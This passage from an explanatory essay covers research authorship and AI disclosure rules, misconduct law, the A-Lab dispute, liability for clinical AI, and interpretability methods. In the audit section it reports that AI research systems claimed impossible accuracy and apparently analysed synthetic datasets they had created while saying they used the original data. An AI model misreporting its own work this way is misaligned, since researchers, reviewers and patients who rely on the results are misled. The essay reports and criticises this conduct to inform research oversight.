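The ICMJE's wording offers a good reply to this objection. The postdoc can answer for her assay, and her colleagues know to ask her about it. If an agent ran the assay, nobody can answer for it unless one of the researchers has taken responsibility for that part. The objection shows that no single author needs to answer for everything, but it doesn't show that part of a study can have nobody to answer for it.

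Step 5 matters more than it appears to. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* concludes that humans are responsible because chatbots cannot be. This doesn't follow by itself, since there might be no one who is responsible, as Matthias feared. The argument also needs a rule that someone must answer for the work. Journals are free to impose that rule because they can refuse to publish a study that nobody will stand behind. Since the rule concerns answering for the work, it can hold even when no one deserves blame.

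The rule can also leave a paper with no possible author. Suppose a scientist gives an agent a research goal, reads the finished manuscript two weeks later and approves it. The agent can't be accountable, and the scientist hasn't contributed substantially to the research. Resnik and colleagues would require her to do more, ideally from the start. Otherwise, she would have to audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment. They reject dropping responsibility from the definition of authorship, because flawed data can lead to the approval of an unsafe medical product.

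Their remedy may delay a correct and useful result until somebody has done enough work to sign it. It also gives scientists a reason to exaggerate their own part. But the extra work is mostly checking, which was necessary anyway.

### What journals now require

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Authors must disclose at submission whether they used AI and describe how, in both the cover letter and the paper. They should review and edit the output, and they may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Failing to disclose may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

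The same revision added a rule on data that applies to every study, with or without AI. ICMJE now expects all authors to be able to review the data behind the results, and editors may ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis. A researcher who has seen only an agent's summary would find that question hard to answer.

Other rules have become more specific. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, updated its guidance in August. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that authors remain responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit. *AI and authorship* sets out a journal's requirement that authors verify citations, data, code, statistical claims and conclusions. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, issued a policy in September that grades uses of AI by risk. Feng's *Springer Nature Updates Its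 AI Policy* (2026) reports that polishing language and cleaning data carry limited risk, while help with interpreting results calls for closer supervision. The publisher does not allow researchers to use AI to generate their conclusions.

A journal can enforce such rules by rejecting or retracting a paper. *AI Can Assist Research, but People Must Bear the Responsibility* (Li, 2026) recounts a case that the Chinese journal editor Sun Shujun described in a talk. Reviewers suspected that a manuscript cited nonexistent papers. The author admitted writing it with ChatGPT without checking the text or its sources and offered to delete the faulty passages, but the journal still rejected it. Knowledgespeak's *COPE issues revised retraction guidelines addressing paper mills and third-party involvement* reports that, under the revised guidelines, journals should retract published papers when it is uncertain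 who is accountable for them or when authors concealed their use of AI.

A methods section can name the model used without showing which decisions it influenced. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) therefore proposes that researchers keep a short record of those decisions as they work.

### A study too large for anyone to check

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made what the company called its first discovery in molecular biology (MIT Technology Review, Japanese edition, 2026). Work on this scale is a hard test for the argument, because the people who sign the paper may be unable to check all the work.

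Suppose four biologists ask 900 agents which genes protect nerve cells from a toxin. The agents run 12,000 analyses and settle on one gene. At 20 minutes each, checking all the analyses would take 4,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for each biologist.

They could check a random sample instead. If a fraction p of the analyses is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one faulty analysis is

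1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one analysis in a hundred is faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty analysis. Checking that sample takes each biologist about 25 hours. If they find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below one percent, provided they would recognise an error.

But one percent of 12,000 is still 120 faulty analyses, and the conclusion about the gene may depend on only five of the 12,000. A random sample of 300 would probably miss all five. The biologists should therefore trace which analyses support the conclusion, check each of those and repeat the decisive experiment themselves. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, similarly says that people who delegate data analysis need to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether they can reproduce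 the result.

After this work, the four biologists could honestly sign the paper. They couldn't vouch for all 12,000 analyses, but they could defend the conclusion and investigate any analysis that a reader challenged, as the ICMJE's fourth condition requires. They could not sign if the agents had kept no usable files, or if no one could follow the reasoning. In that case they should present the gene as a suggestion for others to test, or wait.

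### When failing to check becomes misconduct

Rejection is a mild penalty compared with a finding of research misconduct, which can end a career. In the United States, a federal regulation governs such findings in biomedical and behavioural research funded by the Public Health Service. Universities investigate allegations, and the government's Office of Research Integrity oversees their investigations.

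Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard explain in *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* that the federal regulation defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the research record becomes inaccurate. Honest error is not misconduct. Failing to disclose AI use does not by itself meet the definition of fabrication or falsification, so a journal may treat as misconduct something that the regulation does not.

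If a researcher publishes a dataset that an agent invented, the paper contains made-up data, but the researcher's state of mind is a harder issue. A finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the 2005 version of the HHS regulation left these words undefined. HHS revised the regulation in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and all its requirements apply from the start of 2026. Institutions must follow the new version for any allegation they receive from that date (Mohseni, 2026, *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct*).

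Under the revised rule, researchers are reckless if they propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The draft had referred to acting without proper caution despite a known risk, according to Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*. The change makes recklessness harder to prove, because someone who ran a few inadequate checks acted without proper caution but was hardly indifferent. Hinckley Allen's *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations* links the final wording to an administrative law judge's 2018 recommended decision.

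Three hypothetical researchers each use an agent that invents 200 blood-pressure readings. The first has caught her agent inventing data before but submits the paper without opening the data files, which seems clearly reckless. The second reruns the code and compares a sample of readings with the clinic's records, but happens to miss the invented ones. He has made an honest error. The third has never heard that agents invent data and checks nothing. She took no more care than the first, but on a literal reading she was not reckless because she did not know of the risk.

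It would be a bad result if ignorance of AI's risks protected researchers, and the excuse is getting harder to believe. The ICMJE warns authors in its recommendations that AI can produce authoritative-sounding output that is wrong. An investigator could reasonably ask how a researcher who submitted a paper to a journal that follows those recommendations had not learned of the risk.

Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* describes a common kind of misconduct case, in which an early-career researcher allegedly cheated and a supervisor failed to notice. A scientist who uses an AI agent is in much the same position as that supervisor, except that a university that clears the scientist may have nobody else to make a finding against, whereas one that clears the supervisor can still make a finding against the junior researcher. The university can still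 have the paper corrected even if it makes no finding.

### What audits of AI-written research have found

Audits support the warnings. An early one examined The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that takes a project from idea to finished paper. According to the publishing-services company Enago, the system's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers the system produced in that evaluation. Sakana has since replaced that version, so the evaluation is now mainly of historical interest.

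Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes how Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested the replacement, AI Scientist-v2, along with Agent Laboratory, a system from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University. The team gave the systems a task on a dataset to which it had deliberately added noise, which limits how accurate any honest method can be. If someone randomly flips 10 percent of a dataset's labels, for instance, even a method that has learned the true pattern perfectly will match only about 90 percent of the labels.

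AI Scientist-v2 reported 95 percent and sometimes 100 percent accuracy, which was impossible given the noise. Both systems appeared to have sometimes created synthetic datasets and analysed those, while reporting that they had used the original data. A person who did this knowingly would be fabricating results. Shah's team also looked for subtler faults, such as picking favourable datasets and reporting only positive results, and developed an algorithm to flag them.

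A reader of the finished paper could easily miss such faults, because the false statement is in the description of the method. Peer reviewers usually see little beyond the paper itself. When the company Autoscience submitted four papers by its system Carl to an AI conference, with varying amounts of human help, reviewers who didn't know about the machine accepted three. This suggests that ordinary peer review can't be relied on to reveal how a study was produced, though it doesn't mean the accepted papers were wrong. Shah wants journals and conferences to examine the logs and code as well.

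Developers often add a second agent to criticise the first one's work. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. It cites a 2026 study by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in task success, and the surrounding software for 1.5 percent. In the paper's own experiment, 12 leading models from four providers tended to converge on similar hypotheses. Models that propose similar hypotheses may also overlook the same mistakes, though the experiment didn't test that. This is a position paper, but an author would be unwise to treat one model's approval of another's work as an independent check.

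### The A-Lab dispute

These audits mostly concern research done on computers, where someone can rerun the code. A laboratory result is harder to recheck. The best-documented dispute over a result from an automated laboratory is in inorganic chemistry, but biologists who use such laboratories could face the same problems.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Nature, 2023) that the A-Lab in Berkeley made 41 of 58 targeted novel compounds, or 71 percent, in 17 days. The targets were compounds that calculations by the Materials Project and Google DeepMind had predicted to be stable. Software planned the recipes, robots carried them out, and software interpreted the products.

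That interpretation relied on X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so software can compare the measured pattern with the one the target should produce. However, different arrangements can produce very similar patterns, especially in a powder that contains several substances. A match may therefore be weak evidence that the laboratory has made its target.

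Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the paper in a widely shared series of posts on X, and he and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results with colleagues. According to da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, they concluded that none of the compounds was truly new and that many of the supposed discoveries came from errors in analysis or from reinterpreting what was already known.

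The paper's authors, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied formally in *Author Correction* (2026). They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. The authors removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and found the evidence for 4 inconclusive, which lowers the success rate to about 62 percent of the original targets.

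The researchers wrote that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

In the correction, the A-Lab team therefore answered the two criticisms differently. Its recheck upheld most of the software's conclusions about whether the lab had made the compounds it reported, but the team gave up the claim that had made the paper famous, that the compounds were new. The team's explanation is only partly convincing, because a chemist who reads "novel materials" in the title of a Nature paper will naturally take it to mean new to science. People chose that word, so a better diffraction program would not have prevented its use.

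All 16 authors' names are on the correction, and any damage to reputations fell on them. The paper remains in print. Much of the burden fell on others, including the chemists who did the reanalysis, who had no part in the project, and anyone who relied on the original claims in the meantime. In Bovens's terms, accountability worked, since experts questioned the authors, who had to reply in public and change the record. But correcting the results of 17 days of automated work took more than two years and depended on outsiders who were willing to check them.

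### Robin and a drug for eye disease

People and machines shared the work more evenly in a biological study that used Robin, a system of research agents from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse. The study concerned dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. According to Undark, Robin searched the literature, identified a possible treatment, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data. The candidate was ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug.

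Bisht and colleagues point out that human researchers specified the problem, provided the dataset and defined what would count as success. Researchers also carried out the laboratory experiments, because Robin has no robots.

This makes it fairly clear whom to ask about much of the study. If the cells in the experiment were a poor stand-in for a human eye, the researchers who accepted that test can explain why. If somebody in the laboratory mixed up two samples, that person can check the notebook. But Robin did the literature search and the data analysis, so nobody can answer for those steps unless a member of the team reads the key papers and reruns the analysis before signing.

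The analysis deserves the most attention, because Shah's team found systems reporting results from data they had made up at that stage. There is no evidence that Robin did this. People ran the experiments that produced its data, so they can compare its figures with the original measurements. They should do so before anyone plans a trial, because a promising result in cells is a long way from a treatment, and the first patients to take ripasudil for this disease would be relying on that result.

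## Who is legally liable when clinical AI harms a patient

If a drug injures a patient because somebody trusted a faulty analysis, liability law decides who owes her compensation. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from older cases about doctors, drugs and ordinary software.

### Negligence and product liability

A patient who sues for negligence in the United States or Germany has to prove that the doctor or hospital owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby injured her, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same situation. Courts used to equate this standard with customary practice, but they now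 look more at what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available, so the standard for using a new tool is open to dispute.

A hospital can itself be negligent, for instance by buying a tool without testing it on its own patients' records. It is also liable for its employees' negligence under a rule called vicarious liability.

In a product liability claim, the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. American courts recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A sepsis model trained on patients unlike those it is used on might have a design defect, and a company that knew its model missed most cases and told nobody might be liable for failing to warn. In theory it doesn't matter how careful the manufacturer was, but American courts often judge designs and warnings by asking what a reasonable manufacturer would have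 done, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence.

A family can sue the hospital and the manufacturer at the same time. The relatives of the man who died of sepsis might sue the hospital for setting the alarm at 10 percent and the manufacturer for a model that put his risk at 6 percent. The hospital would argue that the model was poor, and the manufacturer would reply that an alarm set at 5 percent would have gone off.

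### Following advice and rejecting it

When an AI tool advises a doctor on a patient's treatment, the advice may be right or wrong, and the doctor may or may not follow it. The table shows who could be liable under American negligence law in each case, and where a product liability claim might be added.

| Advice | Doctor's response | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows it | Normally nobody. The patient may still do badly, but no breach of duty caused it |
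| Correct | Rejects it | The doctor, if a careful colleague would have followed it, and the hospital that employs her |
| Wrong | Follows it | The doctor, if a careful colleague would have noticed the error; the hospital, if it chose or monitored the tool badly; the developer, through a product claim or for its own negligence |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Normally nobody, because the error did no harm |

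A doctor who rejects bad AI advice gets no credit for it in court, because the unharmed patient has no reason to sue and courts see only the cases where rejecting the advice went badly.

The table also depends on whether the advice is correct, which the doctor doesn't know when she decides. She can usually tell only whether it matches standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues describe an argument by Price and others that American law may discourage doctors from using AI well for this reason. If a tool recommends an unusually high dose of chemotherapy and the doctor gives the usual dose, she can defend herself by pointing to standard practice. If she gives the high dose and it harms the patient, she has to justify the departure. The legally safest way to use the tool would then be to confirm what she already planned to do, and patients who need something different wouldn't benefit from its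 advice.

Doctors also face a growing risk of liability for overruling AI or not using it. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, describes an emerging argument that a doctor could be negligent for not using a tool that is highly accurate or has become standard in her field. A radiologist might dismiss a shadow that the software marked and learn a year later that it was cancer. *Radiologist burnout* points out that some hospitals permanently store the software's marks on the image. The patient's lawyer could then show the jury the mark she overruled, but the jury may never see the hundreds of false alarms she was right to dismiss.

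A doctor who follows the tool can also be liable. According to Iong, most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision, and a doctor who carelessly relies on a flawed recommendation is in much the same position as one who misread a test. Iong worries that fear of being judged in hindsight will push doctors to defer to the machine against their own judgement.

The law requires reasonable care whether a doctor follows an AI recommendation or rejects it. A doctor who examined the patient, considered the recommendation and recorded her reasons has a good defence either way. But if she has no means of telling good advice from bad, or no time to try, she can be sued for either choice without having been able to make a better one.

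### What mock jurors think

A doctor's risk of liability depends partly on how jurors react to AI. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues recruited 2,000 Americans for an experiment using scenarios from Price's group, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Tacconelli and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, repeated it in 2023 and 2024 with new samples of American and German adults and with doctors from four German university hospitals. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. In an American trial, each side hires its own experts and a lay jury usually chooses between them.

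Each participant read one of four versions of a story about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. Her doctor consults the hospital's usual AI system about her chemotherapy dose and accepts or rejects its recommendation, and Ella comes to harm. Participants imagined that she had sued and that nobody disputed the treatment had caused the harm. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 248 German doctors and 1,358 German adults.

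A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose gives a nonstandard one, and vice versa, so the average ratings are easiest to read when grouped by the dose Ella received.

| Dose given | AI's advice | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard, accepted | 5.16 | about 6.1 | 4.80 |
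| Nonstandard | Standard, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among American adults, following the AI's recommendation raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose she gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by another 0.29. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, these two effects nearly cancelled out, so a doctor who accepted the advice was rated about the same as one who rejected it. This counts against the prediction that jurors would punish her for accepting unusual advice. The estimated difference ranges from 0.1 points in favour of rejecting to 0.36 in favour of accepting.

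The German doctors gave even more weight to the AI. The researchers conclude that both standard care and the AI's advice mattered in all three groups. The doctors' results only weakly support this, because the dose itself made no statistically significant difference to their ratings. The simpler explanation that they mainly cared whether their colleague had agreed with the AI fits about as well. But the sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the dose.

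These results are easy to overstate. Every average in the table is above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average rated even the doctor who overruled the AI to give a nonstandard dose as more reasonable than not. A difference of 0.7 points might change few verdicts. Participants also read a short story without hearing from lawyers or rival experts or deliberating with other jurors. Far fewer people had used AI at the time.

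In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often if an AI tool had found the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without one. Buying an AI tool can therefore raise the legal risk for the doctors who use it, even if it makes them better at their job.

In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Khullar and colleagues compared the American public with American doctors in 2021 and found that the public was more inclined to hold the doctor liable, while doctors were more inclined to blame the vendor. Since American juries are drawn from the public, doctors may overestimate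 how sympathetic jurors will be to them.

Many people who work with clinical AI don't know the law well. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* tested 109 clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff at one Romanian centre between February and May 2026. Participants scored an average of 11.6 out of 20 on questions about liability for AI errors, and only about a quarter were familiar with the EU AI Act. Those who knew more were also more confident about disclosing an error, but a survey like this can't show that their knowledge caused their confidence.

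### Why developers are hard to sue

A patient may prefer to sue the company that made the tool, especially if her doctor acted reasonably. She then has to prove that the model was defective, meaning worse than it should have been. One wrong answer isn't enough, because every model makes some errors. To prove a defect in many American states, she has to show that the company could reasonably have adopted a better design. For a neural network, she may need an expert to testify that different training data would have prevented the error, and much of the evidence for that is in the company's files.

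Iong points out that if the tool keeps learning after the hospital installs it, the company can also blame what the tool learned after the sale, which makes it unclear what counts as a defect. Matthias's lift manufacturer used the same defence.

Causation is also hard to prove. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that when nobody can follow how a system reached its output, it is harder to establish what caused an error and who was negligent. Even a patient who can prove a defect has to show that the outcome would have been different without it, which is often uncertain when the patient was already very sick.

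Suppose that half of patients like the man with sepsis die if treatment starts late, and 30 percent if it starts on time. Of 100 who are treated late, 50 die, and 20 of those would have survived with prompt treatment. With d for the death rates, the probability that the delay caused any one of these deaths is

(d_late − d_prompt) / d_late = (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 40 percent

American courts usually require a probability of more than 50 percent that the delay caused the death. On these figures, none of the 50 families could win against either the developer or the hospital, although the delay killed 20 people. Some states avoid this result by letting patients claim for the lost chance of survival.

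The hospital's own choices further complicate the question of liability. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello presents a teaching case in which a nurse relies on VitalSign, a sepsis tool that scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts her when the risk reaches 25 percent. Before the hospital had the tool, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift by observing them and using a simpler calculator. If a hospital drops such a check and the tool then fails to flag a patient with sepsis, the developer can argue that the old routine would have detected it.

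Federal law can block a patient's claim. Congress has barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this defeats most state-law claims about devices that have passed premarket approval, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market through an easier route, by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and patients can generally still sue over those. The law is less settled for devices authorised through the FDA's De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) discusses *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), in which the manufacturer of a glucose monitor relied on its De Novo authorisation to resist a patient's claims.

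This rule, called preemption, is easiest to justify when the federal review was thorough, because otherwise a jury would be second-guessing experts who had studied the whole record. It is harder to justify for a model whose performance depends on the hospital using it. Some clinical software isn't legally a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it. Its makers can't claim preemption, and their customers have no federal review to rely on.

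### Contracts that move the cost

In a wrongful-death case that reached Alabama's Supreme Court, a family sued over a tool used to screen for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*. The case is an example of ownership without liability, which Nissenbaum describes as a barrier to accountability. A company can sell a tool because doctors will rely on it, then defend itself in court by citing a clause that leaves the decisions to them.

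A clause that leaves the decision to the doctor is reasonable if doctors can review what the tool tells them. A developer can't know that a particular patient is allergic to a drug or has refused surgery. But leaving the decision to the doctor means little if a screening tool reports a normal result and the doctor has no independent way to check it.

Other clauses change only who pays when the developer is liable. Under an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. If a jury orders a developer to pay a patient $2 million and the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the patient still gets the money, but the hospital pays it. The developer then has less reason to improve the model, even though only the developer can retrain it.

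Hospitals would rather have vendors indemnify them than the reverse. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* recommends that indemnification clauses expressly cover claims about algorithmic bias, but notes that vendors may resist broad indemnities, especially where they use a customer's data to improve models for other clients. A large hospital group may be able to insist, but a small practice will probably have to accept the vendor's terms, which its doctors may never read.

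### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has tried to remove several of these obstacles. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. The new directive covers products that companies put on the market after that date, so claims about a model that a hospital installed earlier stay under the old rules.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or over the internet. A court can consider a system's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise from its own later updates. These rules largely prevent manufacturers from avoiding liability by arguing that the system changed after the sale.

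A patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. For a sepsis model, this might include test results for elderly surgical patients or complaints from other hospitals. American litigants already have broad rights to obtain such evidence, but the rule is a considerable change in much of Europe.

The court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, but it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

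Patients can still lose because a manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. Developers of large neural networks are likely to raise this defence, but it should fail where ordinary testing on a hospital's records would have revealed the defect.

The directive doesn't cover careless use of a sound product. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It too provided for disclosure of evidence and a presumption about causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and Iong lists it as withdrawn. National negligence law therefore still governs claims against a hospital or doctor.

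If the model was at fault, the new rules would help the family of the man with sepsis get evidence and prove their case, but if the problem was the 10 percent threshold, which the hospital chose, they would have to prove negligence under the old rules. They may not know which it was until they have seen the evidence, so they have good reason to start with the manufacturer.

### The American Medical Association's framework

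On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' group in the United States, proposed a new division of liability for clinical AI in a framework that gives physicians, developers and health systems separate responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between the technology and the patient when much of its development and use is outside their control, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. It also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

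Bettelheim and Owens report that the AMA followed this in November with a call for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under the proposal, AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harm that results from errors.

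In one of the AMA's examples, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician can't verify its inputs. Her only real choice is whether to trust the system in general, and the hospital has often made that choice for her. It seems fair that whoever required the tool should bear much of the risk.

The argument for excusing doctors who follow an AI tool is weaker when they could have checked its output. Iong would keep primary liability for clinical decisions with the treating physician as long as AI only assists, and would treat its recommendations as one input among others. Medical Economics (2026) warns that clinicians who passively accept AI's recommendations or notes take on liability for their contents. Excusing doctors regardless would give them a reason to follow the tool every time, and patients would lose a second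 opinion.

Much therefore depends on what "as intended" means. A vendor could write in its instructions that a physician must verify every recommendation. Any doctor who missed an error would then have failed to use the product as intended, and would lose the protection when she needed it. If the law ignored such instructions, a doctor could approve forty orders in an hour and blame the vendor for any errors. A workable rule would have to depend on what checking was realistic with the time and information the doctor had, which is close to the test that negligence law already applies.

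The AMA represents doctors, who would gain from its proposals, and vendors gain from the clauses it opposes. Its strongest argument probably rests on who controls the AI. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim and Owens that American courts increasingly hold companies accountable for the AI systems they build or deploy, and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible." The Alabama case went the other way, so patients can't yet count on courts to hold companies liable.

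### When no doctor decides

When no doctor makes the individual decision, as in the prescribing pilots in Utah, there may be no clinician to sue. Iong proposes shifting liability towards the organisations behind the system as it becomes more autonomous. The developer could be liable for a defective product, and the hospital for the system, much as it is for an employee. Some legal theorists go further and argue that a hospital's duty to provide safe care can't be delegated to a machine.

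Making the hospital pay gives it a reason to test and monitor what it installs, and gives the patient a defendant who probably has money. But hospitals may then avoid useful systems, or spend heavily on supervising safe ones. It would also be unfair to make a hospital pay all the damages for a flaw that only the developer could have found. A right to recover the money from the developer would solve this, unless an indemnification clause removes that right.

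A more radical proposal is to make the AI system a legal person, as a company is, with its own insurance or compensation fund. No country has done this, and Iong argues against it. Any fine would fall on the system's owners, and the people who built or used it could avoid responsibility by blaming the system. The useful part of the idea is the money set aside for patients, which a legislature could require without making the system a legal person.

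The compulsory insurance the AMA is calling for would have a similar effect. Medical Economics notes that most investment in health care AI goes to start-ups, many of which have little operating history. A patient who wins a lawsuit against such a company may find that it has no money. In some American states, a hospital that was only partly at fault could then have to pay the company's share too.

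## What it means to interpret a model, and how the main methods work

The family of the man who died of sepsis could obtain all the manufacturer's files and still not learn why the model put his risk at 6 percent, because the files might contain millions of weights but no reasons that a doctor could agree or disagree with. Researchers have developed several methods for making models easier to understand, but some show less than they seem to.

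### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to people who can't follow how it gets from its input to its output. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell identified in 2016. A company or government may keep the system secret. The person looking at it may not know how to read code. Or the system may be too large for people to reason about, because training adjusts a huge number of values at once and doesn't have to produce concepts that people use.

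The same sepsis model can be opaque in all three ways. A nurse can't see how it works because the manufacturer treats it as a trade secret. If the manufacturer published the code, she still couldn't read it, though the hospital's data scientist could. And if the model is a deep neural network, the data scientist could inspect every weight and still not know why this patient scored 6 percent rather than 12.

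Burrell's main point was that each source of opacity needs its own remedy, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the same idea to governments' oversight of AI. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* points out that regulation can reduce secrecy and education can help people understand code. However, neither removes the opacity that comes from a large network's size.

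Secrecy can also make a system look more complicated than it needs to be. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score that requires more than 130 factors, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*).

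Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, describe two further kinds of opacity. Even a model's developers may be unable to explain how the training data produced the weights, or why the weights turn a particular input into a particular output. Most explanation methods address only the second problem, but a patient who argues in court that better training data would have prevented an error runs into the first.

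### Readable models and later explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to follow how it computes its output. Rudin accepts that no single definition fits every field. An interpretable model might be a short list of rules in one field, and in another a sum of a few terms, or a model whose risk estimate must always rise when a certain measurement rises.

A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to account for an opaque model's output without changing the model. Rudin objects that such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the original model perfectly would be the original model, and nobody would need the opaque version. An explanation therefore has to leave something out, but it can still be right about what a doctor wants to know.

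Rudin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well while using different features from the model itself. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data and could produce the same pattern. If so, the journalists' model could reproduce the scores fairly well while using a feature that COMPAS does not. People harmed by the scores may not care about the difference, but anyone who relied on the journalists' model to repair COMPAS would look for the fault in the wrong place.

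Some explanations cover a whole model and others a single output. A partial dependence plot covers the whole model, showing how its average prediction changes as one feature changes. Averaging can hide opposing effects. If a drug raises the predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it equally for the rest, the plot is flat and the drug seems to have no effect.

LIME, a popular method for explaining single outputs, makes many altered copies of one patient's data and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies most like the real data. The calculation resembles the one the robot Eve uses to score compounds. The resulting weights describe how the model behaves near this patient and may be quite wrong for another.

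### The asthma error

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. They measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which is based on a simple weighted sum, scored 0.77.

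The team nevertheless decided not to use the network on patients, because a different program, whose model was a set of written rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that relied on this rule might send them home without the care that had kept them alive.

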